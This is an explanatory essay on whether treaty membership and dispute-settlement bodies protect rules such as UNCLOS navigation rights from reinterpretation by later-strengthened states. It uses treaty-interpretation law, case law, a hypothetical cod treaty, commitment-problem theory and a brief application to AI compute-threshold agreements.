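# Does joining a treaty with dispute settlement protect its rules from later reinterpretation?

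## What is being asked, and the terms it turns on

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is a 1982 treaty on what states may do on, over and under the oceans. It came into force in November 1994 and had 170 parties by January 2025, according to *S. Res. 331* (2025), a resolution introduced in the U.S. Senate in favour of joining. The United States took a leading part in the negotiations and follows most of the convention, but has never joined. The best-known argument for joining is that the navigation rules in UNCLOS suit the United States, which for now relies on them mainly as unwritten custom, and custom shifts with what states do. On this view, the United States should join soon to hold those rules as treaty rights before countries with growing navies change them.

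American officials have argued this way for nearly two decades. In *Accession to the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention*, Negroponte (2007), then deputy secretary of state, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States should "lock in, as a matter of treaty law" the terms it had won, because coastal states were pressing for more authority over their waters. In *Statement of General Martin E. Dempsey*, Dempsey (2012), then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the case to the same committee. "Customs can be disputed, and they can change," he said, pointing to nations that were expanding both their navies and their maritime claims. Groves (2011), in *Accession to the U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea*, disputed the premise, arguing that naval operations, diplomatic protests and custom had protected American navigation for more than 200 years without the treaty.

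The argument applies beyond ships to any rule that outlives the balance of power in which states wrote it. A state that is strong in some field helps to write a rule, and a state that is weak in that field accepts it, perhaps because the rule does not yet constrain it. Decades later the second state has become strong (a "later-capable state") and wants the rule to mean something else. The question is whether a treaty with a court, tribunal or council attached protects the original meaning better than custom and informal practice would. The hoped-for effect is usually called "lock-in", which means fixing a rule in a form that later changes in power or interest cannot easily alter.

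### Treaties, custom and practice

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Conventions, charters and protocols are generally treaties, but whether a "declaration" is one depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains the full range of terms.

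A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signing a treaty is often not enough to make a state a party. The United States, for example, signed the 1994 agreement that rewrote the seabed-mining part of UNCLOS, but it is still not a party to that agreement or to UNCLOS. Accession is how a state joins a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed, and it has the same legal effect as ratification. A treaty doesn't give rights or duties to a state outside it without that state's consent.

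Customary international law can bind a state without any act of joining. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on codifying international law, require both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Both words and actions count as practice. A state's silence can count as evidence of acceptance if the state was in a position to react to the practice and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

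Courts also pay special attention to the conduct of states with a particular interest in a rule, as Feinman (2024) explains in a survey of the American position in *Lost at the South China Sea*. A country that builds a large fleet acquires such an interest, so its conduct may carry more weight in forming custom just as it gains more reason to want a different rule.

The same rule can exist in both treaty and custom. A treaty may record existing custom, or states outside the treaty may start to follow one of its rules as law until that rule becomes custom for them too. The United States, which has not joined UNCLOS, depends on this overlap when it relies on the convention's rules.

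Informal practice is what states do and say about a rule outside any treaty procedure, such as protests, patrols and political pledges. Feinman counts 29 American freedom-of-navigation operations in 2023, up from 22 the year before, each meant to contest a maritime claim that the United States considers excessive. Some informal practice contributes to customary international law, but much of it, especially political pledges, may never acquire legal force.

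A dispute-settlement body is a court, tribunal, panel or council with power under a treaty to decide disputes about the treaty's meaning or application. If it has compulsory jurisdiction, one party can bring a case without the other agreeing to that particular case. Some treaties let parties exclude certain kinds of dispute by making an opt-out declaration. A ruling formally binds only the states in the case, but international courts try to keep their decisions consistent with earlier ones, so a ruling on the meaning of one word can influence other cases long after the original dispute has ended.

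### Five fates of a fishing limit

Suppose twelve states around a bay conclude a treaty whose only rule is that no party may catch more than 10,000 tonnes of cod a year. One of them, the fictional Norland, has a few small boats and signs willingly. Thirty years later it has the biggest fleet in the bay, and the limit has begun to restrict its catch.

Norland's government might announce that "catch" means fish brought ashore. Its trawlers could then haul up 16,000 tonnes, throw 6,000 back dead and land exactly 10,000. The treaty's text would be unchanged, and Norland would insist that it was keeping to every word. This is *reinterpretation*, which means giving an existing rule a new meaning while claiming to respect it. Whether Norland's reading is legally correct depends on the rules of treaty interpretation, under which the parties' later conduct can count.

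If Norland lands 16,000 tonnes and hides the figures, that is a *breach*, because 16,000 is over the limit under any interpretation. If a breach is serious enough, Article 60 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention allows the other parties, if they are unanimous, to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all of them. In real disputes, states usually also disagree about whether an act is a breach or a reinterpretation. Norland's neighbours will call the discarded cod a breach, but they are right only if "catch" includes discarded fish.

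*Amendment* changes the text openly, as when the twelve states agree to replace 10,000 with 16,000. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the new number does not bind a party that refuses it, and the old limit still applies between that party and Norland. Amendment also worries some people in the American debate. UNCLOS Debate's *Other countries could follow China's lead and push for more restrictive interpretation* includes a passage warning that the parties could rewrite the convention's terms at any time without the United States having a say. This danger differs from a gradual change in customary law, though the proposed remedy is the same.

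Norland could also leave the treaty, which is called *withdrawal*. Many treaties contain an exit clause. If a treaty has none, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. After leaving, Norland can fish as it likes unless custom contains the same limit, because leaving a treaty does not cancel duties that a state has independently of it.

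The parties may also all stop applying the treaty. No government reports its catch or complains, and after a generation the fishing ministries have forgotten the number. Lawyers call this *disuse*, or desuetude. *Desuetude* discusses one definition, "the discontinuance of use of a treaty and its implied termination by consent", and criticizes it for leaving unclear whether the long neglect itself ends the treaty or is a sign that the parties have tacitly agreed to end it.

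Of the five fates, reinterpretation seems the best suited to a dispute-settlement body. The neighbours are arguing only about the meaning of a word, which a tribunal can decide without anyone having to find missing fish or contest a signature. A tribunal can do very little about withdrawal or a lawful amendment. A state blocked from one of the five may also turn to another, which makes it harder to judge whether lock-in works. If a tribunal rejects Norland's reading of "catch", Norland may comply, but it may also cheat or withdraw. So even if nobody reinterprets a treaty, its rules may not have survived.

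### Membership, adjudication and what counts as success

The claim about UNCLOS combines being a party to the treaty with having a body that decides disputes, though one can exist without the other.

Membership could help protect a treaty's rules even without a court. A party can point to a fixed text that its rivals have also accepted, it has a say over amendments, and it sits in the meetings where states argue about what the words require. Negroponte relied mostly on this argument, saying that treaty rights and a seat in the treaty's institutions would guard against changes in state practice that move customary law in the wrong direction. Locklear was more careful. In *Statement of Admiral Samuel J. Locklear*, he told senators that treaty law is less open to change than custom, but "it is not immune from change", since the parties can together alter the rules or adopt a particular reading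 of them.

The same admiral also assured his audience that joining would not put American forces under international courts, because UNCLOS lets parties exempt disputes about military activities and the United States would use that exemption in full. The sponsors of the 2025 U.S. Senate resolution say that membership would help the country intervene in disputes over navigation and defend its reading of the convention. Their example is whether coastal states may regulate foreign military activities in their exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles out where the coastal state controls the resources. Both statements can be true. But a state that exempts military activities has joined mostly for the first benefit, and evidence about what courts achieve is of little use in judging what it would gain on the issue that matters most to its navy.

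Adjudication without membership is harder to find, because states usually gain access to a tribunal by joining the treaty. When the United States asked to send an observer to the hearing in the South China Sea arbitration, the tribunal refused because only interested states that were parties to UNCLOS could attend. The useful comparisons are therefore between parties that face a tribunal on a given question and parties that do not.

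The two cases also differ in whose membership matters. In the American version, the state that wants protection is the one that would join, and the states it worries about, China and Russia, are already members. In the fishing treaty, every state is a member from the start, and the question is whether Norland's consent will hold it to the rules. The cases involve separate mechanisms, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the first, a state gains standing to object by joining. In the second, other members can hold a state to a promise it made long ago, before it gained its present capability.

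"Protection" can also mean more than one thing. Suppose a neighbour takes Norland to a tribunal and wins, and the judges hold that "catch" includes fish thrown back dead. The legal meaning has stayed stable, but the other ten states may not go on accepting it. Some may privately like Norland's reading because they have built trawlers of their own. Norland's fleet also may or may not comply with the ruling by stopping at 10,000 tonnes.

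Any of these three outcomes (stable legal meaning, continued acceptance by other states, conforming behaviour by the strong one) can occur without the others. Norland might lose in court, find that no other state shares its reading, and go on fishing. Or it might stay under the limit for years because cod prices are low, in which case its compliance shows nothing about the treaty. People in the debate easily confuse these outcomes. For example, the U.S. Senate resolution cites a May 2019 vote by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the standing court under UNCLOS, as a rejection of Russia's arguments. The tribunal voted 19 to 1 that Russia must immediately release three Ukrainian naval vessels and 24 servicemen. Such a lopsided vote is good evidence about the law, but it doesn't show what Russia did next.

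### Why artificial intelligence raises the question

Rules on AI could follow the same course as the cod treaty. States may agree on limits while only a few of them can train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The other states give up little when they sign a limit on training. Some may later acquire the chips, power stations and engineers, and their interests will then be different when they interpret the treaty.

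The limits that come up most often concern computing power. A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A *compute threshold* is a total number of FLOP above which a rule applies. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 116 days, running continuously, to reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

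Norland left the 10,000-tonne figure alone and reinterpreted the word "catch". "Training run" could be reinterpreted in the same way, even though the number attached to it also looks hard to reinterpret, because someone has to decide what counts toward the total. The treaty, if there is one, may or may not specify who decides.

### The evidence, and why it has to be combined

Legal doctrine shows which changes of meaning the law permits and who may make them, but not how often governments try to change a treaty's meaning or how often they succeed. Theories of international politics explain why a rising state might accept an old rule or bend it, but they need to be tested against cases. The closest case to the American claim is China's conduct inside UNCLOS while its navy grew. This is only one state under one treaty, and we can't observe how China would have acted if it hadn't joined.

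Statistical studies of many disputes avoid relying on a single case, but their results can be skewed because states choose which treaties to join and which jurisdiction to accept. If most states that join already meant to keep the rules, the data will show members complying even where membership had no effect. Histories of arms control, trade and whaling cover a wider range of dispute bodies, but the subject changes along with the body, so a rule on tariffs may have held for reasons unrelated to its judges.

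In *Change in international law paths, processes, power*, Krisch, Yildiz and Martínez Esponda (2026) combine close study with statistics on 25 cases from eight subfields of international law. They find change far more common than the formal hurdles to it would suggest, which should lower confidence that a treaty's rules will stay the same once agreed. This finding does not by itself settle the comparison at issue here, because a treaty rule can change a good deal and still change less than custom would have. Limits on computing power have no comparable history, because no international limit on training has been in force long enough for a weak state to grow strong under it.

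## How the law lets treaties and customary rules change in meaning

Norland claims that "catch" means fish brought ashore. A lawyer can assess that claim without a tribunal, using the method in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Courts use this method even where the Convention does not formally apply. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a case about boats on a Central American river, the International Court of Justice applied the articles as customary law to an 1858 treaty, although Nicaragua, one of the two states in the case, was not a party to the Convention.

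### From ordinary meaning to the negotiating record

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. In the cod treaty, the ordinary meaning of "catch" could be what a crew hauls up or what it brings home. The context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, the annexes and any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. If an annex told crews to weigh their catch on deck, Norland's reading would be hard to defend. The purpose might matter even more. If the parties wanted to preserve the cod stock, leaving 6,000 tonnes of dead fish uncounted would defeat that purpose. If they wanted to keep cod prices up, Norland would have a better argument, because only landed fish reach the market.

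Under Article 31, the interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning or application, and any later practice in applying it that establishes their agreement on its meaning. The interpreter must also consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties. The twelve states could settle the argument by issuing a joint statement that "catch" includes discarded fish. If all their fishing ministries had openly counted discards for twenty years, that practice could settle it without a statement.

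Under Article 32, the negotiating record is only a supplementary source. An interpreter may always use drafts and minutes to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A shared understanding that the negotiators left out of the text therefore gives a state weak protection. The record can also help a state that wants to change a treaty's meaning. In the 1980s, American officials drew on the negotiating record of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to reinterpret it.

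Article 33 deals with treaties that have several official languages. Each version has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and the interpreter presumes they all mean the same thing. If a difference remains after applying Articles 31 and 32, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions in view of the treaty's purpose.

These sources have no fixed ranking. Courts usually start with the ordinary meaning and then look at later conduct, but they treat interpretation as a single operation. Two competent lawyers can therefore weigh the same materials differently, which gives a state some room to argue for a new reading.

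### When later conduct counts as agreement

A rising state that wants to change a treaty's meaning through conduct has to show "the agreement of the parties", a phrase the Vienna Convention does not explain. The International Law Commission adopted thirteen conclusions on the subject in 2018. The UN General Assembly resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) includes the conclusions in an annex and takes note of them, but does not make them binding. The International Law Commission (2022) published them with commentaries that collect the cases behind each one.

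Agreement here means a common understanding of the treaty that the parties are aware of and accept. It need not be legally binding in itself. Awareness mattered in the dispute over Kasikili/Sedudu Island, on the border between Botswana and Namibia. One side relied on an old official report about the boundary, but Germany, then the colonial power across the river, had apparently never learned of it.

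Every party has to accept the practice, even those that do not take part in it. There is no agreement while parties hold conflicting positions. An arbitral tribunal on Germany's external debts refused to find a tacit understanding in letters from several government agencies because one of them, the Bank of England, had taken a different view.

Tribunals differ in how strictly they apply this. In a dispute over how the United States calculated anti-dumping duties, the European Communities told a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that 76 members followed another practice. The panel replied that even conclusive proof would show only that a considerable number of members had taken a different approach from the United States. The European Court of Human Rights was less strict in *Loizidou v. Turkey*. It described the practice of the member states as "uniform and consistent" while recognising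 that two of them might be exceptions. One dissenting state can therefore block a new reading before one tribunal but perhaps not before another.

As under custom, silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, France had clearly asserted sovereignty over the temple area on behalf of its colony, and the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the claim by not responding within a reasonable time. In the *Beagle Channel* arbitration, Chile had openly exercised authority over disputed islands, and the arbitrators drew an inference from Argentina's silence. Both cases involved territorial disputes between neighbours, where a government has strong reason to object, but a distant party to a treaty with 170 members may have no such reason.

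Other parties also have no deadline for objecting when a government announces a new reading of a thirty-year-old treaty, so nobody can say exactly when their silence has become consent. The Vienna Convention does set a deadline for objecting to reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify some of its provisions for itself. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that does not object within twelve months of being notified has usually accepted the reservation.

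One state's practice counts for much less than practice shared by all the treaty's parties. An interpreter may consider it as a supplementary source under Article 32, and it carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. In the tobacco company Philip Morris's investment case against Uruguay, the tribunal said it would be "quite novel" to give substantial weight to a single state's later statement. The conduct must also be in good faith. An honest mistake in applying a treaty may count as practice, but a manifest misapplication does not. Legally, Norland therefore gains more by announcing its reading of the treaty than by concealing its catch.

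### Interpretation and modification

If the parties' practice can show what a treaty means, it might also be able to change the treaty. The Commission proposed an article allowing this when it drafted the Vienna Convention, but the states at the 1968–69 conference deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many writers think the states merely preferred to leave the question open. Since then, international courts have mostly avoided recognising that practice can modify a treaty.

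The 2018 conclusions presume that parties mean to interpret their treaty by what they do, not to amend or modify it, and add that modification by practice "has not been generally recognized". This protects the text less than it might seem to, because judges who are reluctant to find a modification can accept a very broad interpretation instead. In an example from the International Law Commission, the ordinary meaning of the 1944 convention on civil aviation does not appear to require a charter flight to get permission to land on the way to its destination. States have long demanded permission anyway, and the general view now is that the convention requires it.

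The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. The European Convention on Human Rights contains an exception for the death penalty, but in 2010 the court noted that nearly all member states had signed and ratified a protocol abolishing capital punishment, and that they consistently observed a moratorium on executions. It called this strong evidence that they had amended the convention. WTO members, by contrast, wrote into their dispute rules that rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, and the WTO's Appellate Body has rejected interpretations that would modify an obligation. A treaty's drafters can therefore influence how much its meaning can change later.

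A treaty's meaning can change even when the treaty is hard to amend formally. In a New Zealand case about international child abduction, one judge observed that revising the treaty was impracticable because so many states would have to agree. He concluded that change had to come through interpretation.

### Evolutive interpretation and the San Juan River

Evolutive interpretation means reading a treaty term by its present meaning instead of the meaning it had when the parties made the treaty. The judgment on the San Juan River shows how courts justify it. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". By the time of the case, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists, and the two governments disagreed about whether the treaty covered this traffic.

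Part of the dispute needed only ordinary interpretation. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would cover only cargo, and Costa Rica as "for the purposes of commerce". The International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua's version would make the rest of the sentence meaningless. It also noted that both governments had written "for the purposes of commerce" in the English translations they gave an arbitrator, U.S. President Cleveland, in 1887.

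The remaining dispute was over the word "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 it meant trade in goods, and that only this meaning was faithful to the drafters. Costa Rica relied on nineteenth-century dictionaries to argue that it covered almost any dealings between people, including villagers' visits and officials' rounds. The judges accepted neither reading. They agreed with Nicaragua that the parties' common intention governs, but held that a court may depart from a word's original meaning if the parties' later practice shows a tacit agreement on a new one, or if the parties intended from the start to use a term whose meaning could change.

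The judges relied on the second possibility. They presumed the intention because "comercio" is a generic term, referring to a whole class of activity, and because the treaty was to last forever. Parties that use such a term in such a treaty must know that its meaning is likely to evolve, so a court will generally presume that they intended it to. Costa Rica's right therefore covered passengers, including tourists, as long as someone paid more than a token price for the trip, but it did not cover police boats.

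This makes some sense, because people who write a rule for an unlimited period cannot list every activity that will one day belong to a class such as commerce, and limiting the class to its original members would make the rule less useful over time. Judges have less reason to update precise terms, and courts have usually kept the original meaning of expressions such as "main channel" or the "mouth" of a river. But the distinction is not firm, and in the *Iron Rhine* arbitration, about an old railway between Belgium and the Netherlands, the arbitrators gave even fairly technical rules an evolving meaning to keep the arrangement workable. In its conclusions, the Commission does not favor either original or present meanings in general.

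A drafter who wants a rule to last may well choose broad words and no end date, but both choices make an evolving interpretation more likely. Protest may not prevent it either. The majority based the evolving meaning on the presumed intention of 1858, which needed no later agreement, so a protest from Nicaragua would have made no difference. Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result because tourist boats had used the river for at least a decade and Nicaragua had never protested. On his reasoning, a timely protest could have changed the outcome.

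### How custom changes, and why states protest

Customary law has no agreed text, and the first state to act on a different rule often breaks the old one. In its 1986 judgment on American support for armed groups in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that inconsistent conduct should generally be treated as a breach of the existing custom, not as evidence of a new rule. It added that a state confirms the rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception. If the cod limit were custom, Norland would confirm the limit by arguing that discarded fish are exempt, even while trying to widen the exemption.

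A powerful state can still change customary law quickly when other states like the result. In 1945 the United States, under President Truman, claimed the natural resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed extending from the coast. Other coastal states made similar claims, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice treated Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

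States that dislike such a development have to object. Under custom, protest is evidence that the new practice lacks general acceptance, and it stops others from claiming that the protesting state consented by staying silent. If the new rule forms anyway, a state that has objected throughout may be exempt from it as a persistent objector. In a 1951 case about fishing grounds, the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the closing lines of bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it.

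A persistent objector cannot claim this exemption from a peremptory norm, which is a rule that states may never depart from, such as the ban on genocide. The need to object early is a problem for states that gain capabilities only after a rule has formed. Norland had only a few small boats when the cod rule arose and little reason to object, so it could not claim the exemption thirty years later, when the rule began to harm its interests. Persistent objection is more useful to the states that want to keep the old rule, if they start protesting as soon as Norland's new reading spreads.

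Protest is therefore more effective under a treaty than under custom, at least in principle. Custom requires general acceptance rather than unanimity, so a persistent objector exempts only itself from a new rule. Under Article 31, an agreement on a treaty's interpretation must include all the parties, so a single party can prevent it by continuing to object, without needing a court. A state outside the treaty has no such veto. American patrols and diplomatic notes may help preserve existing custom, as Groves argued, but they cannot stop the parties to UNCLOS from agreeing on a new reading.

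### When later custom meets an older treaty

Changes in customary law can affect the meaning of a treaty's rules even after states have joined it. Under Article 31, interpreters must consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties, and those rules may be newer than the treaty. The meaning of a generic term can also change as general international law develops. In a 1978 case between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean Sea, the International Court of Justice held that the phrase "territorial status" in a Greek reservation took its meaning from the law in force at any given time.

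Lawyers disagree about whether later custom can displace a treaty rule altogether. Under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention, an existing treaty becomes void if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm, but the convention has no equivalent provision for ordinary custom.

Those who think displacement is possible can cite fishing rights as an example. Under a 1958 convention, all waters beyond a coastal state's territorial sea were high seas, where every state was free to fish. Many states later claimed control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts, and by 1985 the International Court of Justice regarded the exclusive economic zone as part of customary law. It is hard to believe that the parties to the 1958 convention still had to let each other fish freely in those waters.

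On the other hand, states that have agreed on an amendment procedure presumably expect everyone to use it. The conduct that creates a new custom may also be what the parties would cite as practice under the treaty. States and courts are reluctant to accept that practice can modify a treaty, and governments could get around that reluctance if the same conduct could displace the treaty as custom. The stronger view is probably that new custom can displace a treaty rule, but only if the parties accept it very widely, in which case few of them would still want to enforce the old rule.

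### What a judgment does to everyone else

Article 59 of the International Court of Justice's Statute makes a decision binding only on the parties and only in that case. UNCLOS has a similar rule for its own tribunals, so the 2016 South China Sea award formally binds only the Philippines and China. Even between the same two states, a ruling settles only what the judges had to decide. Costa Rica and Nicaragua both cited Cleveland's 1888 award, but the International Court of Justice found nothing in it about the meaning of "comercio", because nobody had asked Cleveland to interpret the word.

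A judgment binds only the parties to the case, but its reasoning has much wider influence. The judges in the San Juan case took their test for evolving terms from the Aegean Sea judgment, which concerned two other countries and interpreted a reservation made by one of them. They called that reasoning "fully transposable" to treaty terms in general. The Commission then used the San Juan judgment to illustrate its conclusion on evolving terms. A government that was not a party to either case may reject the test, but its lawyers will have to explain why.

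A court can also produce a reading that no government had proposed. The San Juan judges rejected both proposed definitions of commerce and wrote their own. They also found that people living on the Costa Rican bank could use the river for everyday needs such as reaching schools and doctors. They accepted that the navigation clause did not give this right, but inferred it from the treaty as a whole, reasoning that its drafters could not have meant to deny villagers such use of the river.

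If the parties dislike a court's reading of a treaty, they can agree on a different one, but only if every party accepts it. Adding a tribunal to a treaty therefore gives judges some of the power over its meaning that the parties would otherwise keep. This helps preserve the original meaning only if the judges prefer that meaning, and they may have good legal reasons not to.

### One announcement and 166 states

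Suppose 166 states around the world now follow the cod rule, each with its own limit. Norland announces that only fish brought ashore count as catch. Twenty states agree, 15 protest and 130 stay silent.

If the rule is custom, the announcement changes nothing at first, because Norland and its supporters make up about 13 percent of the states, far short of a general practice. But if they fish openly on the new reading for years, and the silent states know about it and have reason to react, a court could treat the silence as acceptance. Support would then rise to 151 states, or 91 percent, and the rule would probably have changed. The 15 protesters could keep the old rule for themselves if they had objected from the start and never stopped. If the protesters include most of the world's big fishing nations, the new practice is hardly representative, and the change may fail. If most of the silent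 states are landlocked, their silence is weak evidence of acceptance.

Under a *treaty without a tribunal*, the 15 protests should prevent any agreement of the parties on the new reading, even if all 130 silent states accept it. The conduct of Norland and its supporters is then only a supplementary aid to interpretation. Norland's reading could still be correct if the ordinary meaning and purpose of "catch" favour it. But nobody has the power to decide, so Norland can keep fishing by its own reading while the 15 states keep protesting.

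The protesting states' other remedies are limited. Even if Norland's conduct amounts to a serious breach, its 20 supporters would block the unanimous decision needed to suspend the treaty. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and Norland, but that would release Norland from the limit the state wanted to enforce. If the protesters eventually stop objecting, their silence may give Norland the agreement it lacked at the beginning.

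Under a *treaty with a tribunal*, one of the 15 can sue if the tribunal has compulsory jurisdiction and Norland has not excluded this kind of dispute. The judges will not decide by how many states support each side. They will start with the text and purpose, note that the parties disagree, and perhaps ask whether "catch" is a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration. If the claimant wins, Norland owes it a binding duty to count discarded fish. The judgment places no such duty on Norland's supporters, and the silent states may choose whether to follow it, but any state that repeats Norland's argument will face a judgment that rejected it.

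The claimant may also lose. The judges could decide that modern fisheries law has given "catch" a meaning closer to Norland's, or devise a third definition that suits neither side. If Norland won, the other 14 protesters could still object, and their objections would still prevent agreement among all the parties. But Norland could answer them with a judgment in its favour, which it could not have obtained under a treaty without a tribunal.

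## What theory predicts when a member state grows stronger

When Norland signed the cod treaty, its neighbours might have guessed that it would one day build a large fleet and asked it to promise never to use that fleet to bend the rule. Norland could have promised sincerely, but all the parties would have known that the promise would only start to matter once Norland was strong enough to ignore it.

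Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard account of what political scientists call a commitment problem. In his model, two states divide something they both want. In each period, state A demands a share, and state B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war starts low and then rises for good. Once it has risen, A will demand as much as B would concede to avoid a war, and A cannot bind itself in advance to demand less. B foresees this and may attack early, while its own chances are still good. Both states would prefer some lasting peaceful division to war, but nobody can guarantee it. Better diplomacy wouldn't help, because the states in the model already understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change.

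Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails when one side's power grows, within a single period, by more than the states would save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a share *d* of what is at stake, and state A's chance of defeating state B is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. For example, if war would destroy 20 percent of the value, B fights when A's chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points and concedes when the rise is smaller.

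Gradual growth is therefore more likely to lead to concessions than to a rupture. Powell also examines a model by Fearon in which each concession makes the rising state a little stronger and so able to ask for more. As long as no single concession shifts the balance sharply, the states never fight, and the rising state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other state to accept. If Norland followed this pattern, each of its steps would be too small to be worth a confrontation. It would first stop counting undersized cod, then damaged cod, and only after some years everything its crews threw back.

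These are models of war, and no state in the bay is likely to invade another over cod. Neighbours who anticipate Norland's fleet can take milder steps, such as insisting on a tighter definition of "catch" at the outset. The models also mostly treat each state as a single actor. Powell relaxes this assumption in a variant where a ruling faction chooses war because winning would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would gain more from a settlement. Similarly, a Norland government that depends on trawler owners might push the new reading even if losing the cod stock would hurt the country more than the extra fish would help it.

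The general point about war also applies to treaties. States that strike a bargain will argue over it when the balance of power between them shifts, unless something independent of that balance keeps the bargain in force. Fearon assumes that no third party can guarantee agreements. A tribunal is a third party, but it can only declare what the states agreed and cannot force Norland to stop fishing.

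### Who fills the gaps

No treaty settles in advance how to count every kind of fish, net and discard, which leaves Norland room to reinterpret the rules. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter, in *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, take up the argument that complexity and uncertainty make contracts between states "necessarily incomplete". Somebody has to decide the cases the text leaves open, and by then the balance of power may have changed.

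*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that in most areas of international relations, the states that a vague rule is supposed to restrain also interpret it. No central legislature exists to overturn a self-serving reading. The commitment problem can therefore arise even when nobody openly breaks the treaty. Norland doesn't have to go back on its old promise if, once it is strong, it can decide what the promise's vague terms mean.

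Abbott and his co-authors describe how drafters can limit this through three features, which together they call legalization. *Obligation* means a rule legally binds the states. *Precision* means it defines the required conduct unambiguously. *Delegation* means third parties may interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each can be high or low independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West agreement on security in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The European Economic Community's early competition rules were binding but mostly vague, and the European courts and the Commission, the Community's executive, made them more detailed over time.

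Precise rules and delegation to a tribunal are partly substitutes. When a rule is vague, each state interprets it for itself unless the treaty gives that job to a tribunal's judges. States that distrust judges therefore ask for detailed rules. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime because it opposed any broad grant of authority to the court.

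But a more precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues note that a "drive slowly" sign may slow traffic more than a 55 mph limit if people on that road normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Precise exceptions can also become loopholes. They leave compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers can ask whether legalization affects it. Under that definition, a rule can rank high on all three features and still fail to change what states do.

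### Judges, plaintiffs and enforcement

Tribunals differ in who appoints the judges, who can bring a case and who carries out the ruling. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter use these differences to define two ideal types. In *interstate* dispute resolution, governments control all three. In *transnational* dispute resolution, the judges are insulated from governments, individuals and firms can bring cases, and national courts enforce the rulings. The International Court of Justice is close to the interstate type, and the European Court of Justice, the European Union's top court, is close to the transnational one.

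Tribunals that are easier to access tend to receive more cases. From their founding to the late 1990s, the International Court of Justice averaged 1.7 cases a year and the European Community's court averaged 100.1. Keohane and colleagues warn that more controlled studies are needed before treating access as the cause.

Under interstate dispute settlement, some government has to confront a state that is growing stronger at every stage, and weaker governments may not dare. When a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, ruled for Mexico in a dispute over an American law protecting dolphins from tuna fishing, the United States induced Mexico to drop the case before anyone could enforce the decision. In the Nicaragua case, the United States tried in 1984 to exclude disputes with Central American states from the International Court of Justice's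 jurisdiction, with immediate effect. The court found that it had jurisdiction anyway, and the United States stayed away from the rest of the proceedings. It refused to comply with the 1986 judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. In 1990 it asked a new Nicaraguan government to abandon the country's claim for more than $2 billion in damages, reportedly as a condition of future aid.

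Under a transnational system, Norland's own coastal fishermen could challenge the trawler policy in a Norland court. If they won, the government would have to defy its own judges to keep the policy, and this pressure would not weaken as Norland grew stronger than its neighbours. However, Keohane and his co-authors expect such systems to work best among liberal democracies with independent courts. Where nondemocracies are involved, they expect states to rely almost entirely on interstate dispute settlement. A treaty among rivals with different political systems will therefore probably get an interstate tribunal, which a strong state can resist more easily.

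Judges can also develop a rule themselves, as in the San Juan case. The European Court of Justice declared European law supreme over national law, although the founding treaty gave no explicit basis for this and its drafters had intended something much closer to an interstate system.

### The argument over independent tribunals

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made the best-known general case for lock-in in *After Victory* (2001). He argues that a state that wins a major war can make its advantages last by building institutions that also restrain its own power. Weaker states then have a reason to join, and members have more to lose by leaving as everyone adapts to the arrangement. Keohane and his co-authors describe a similar effect, in which states favour existing practices because they have already invested in them, and lose more from exclusion as the benefits of membership grow.

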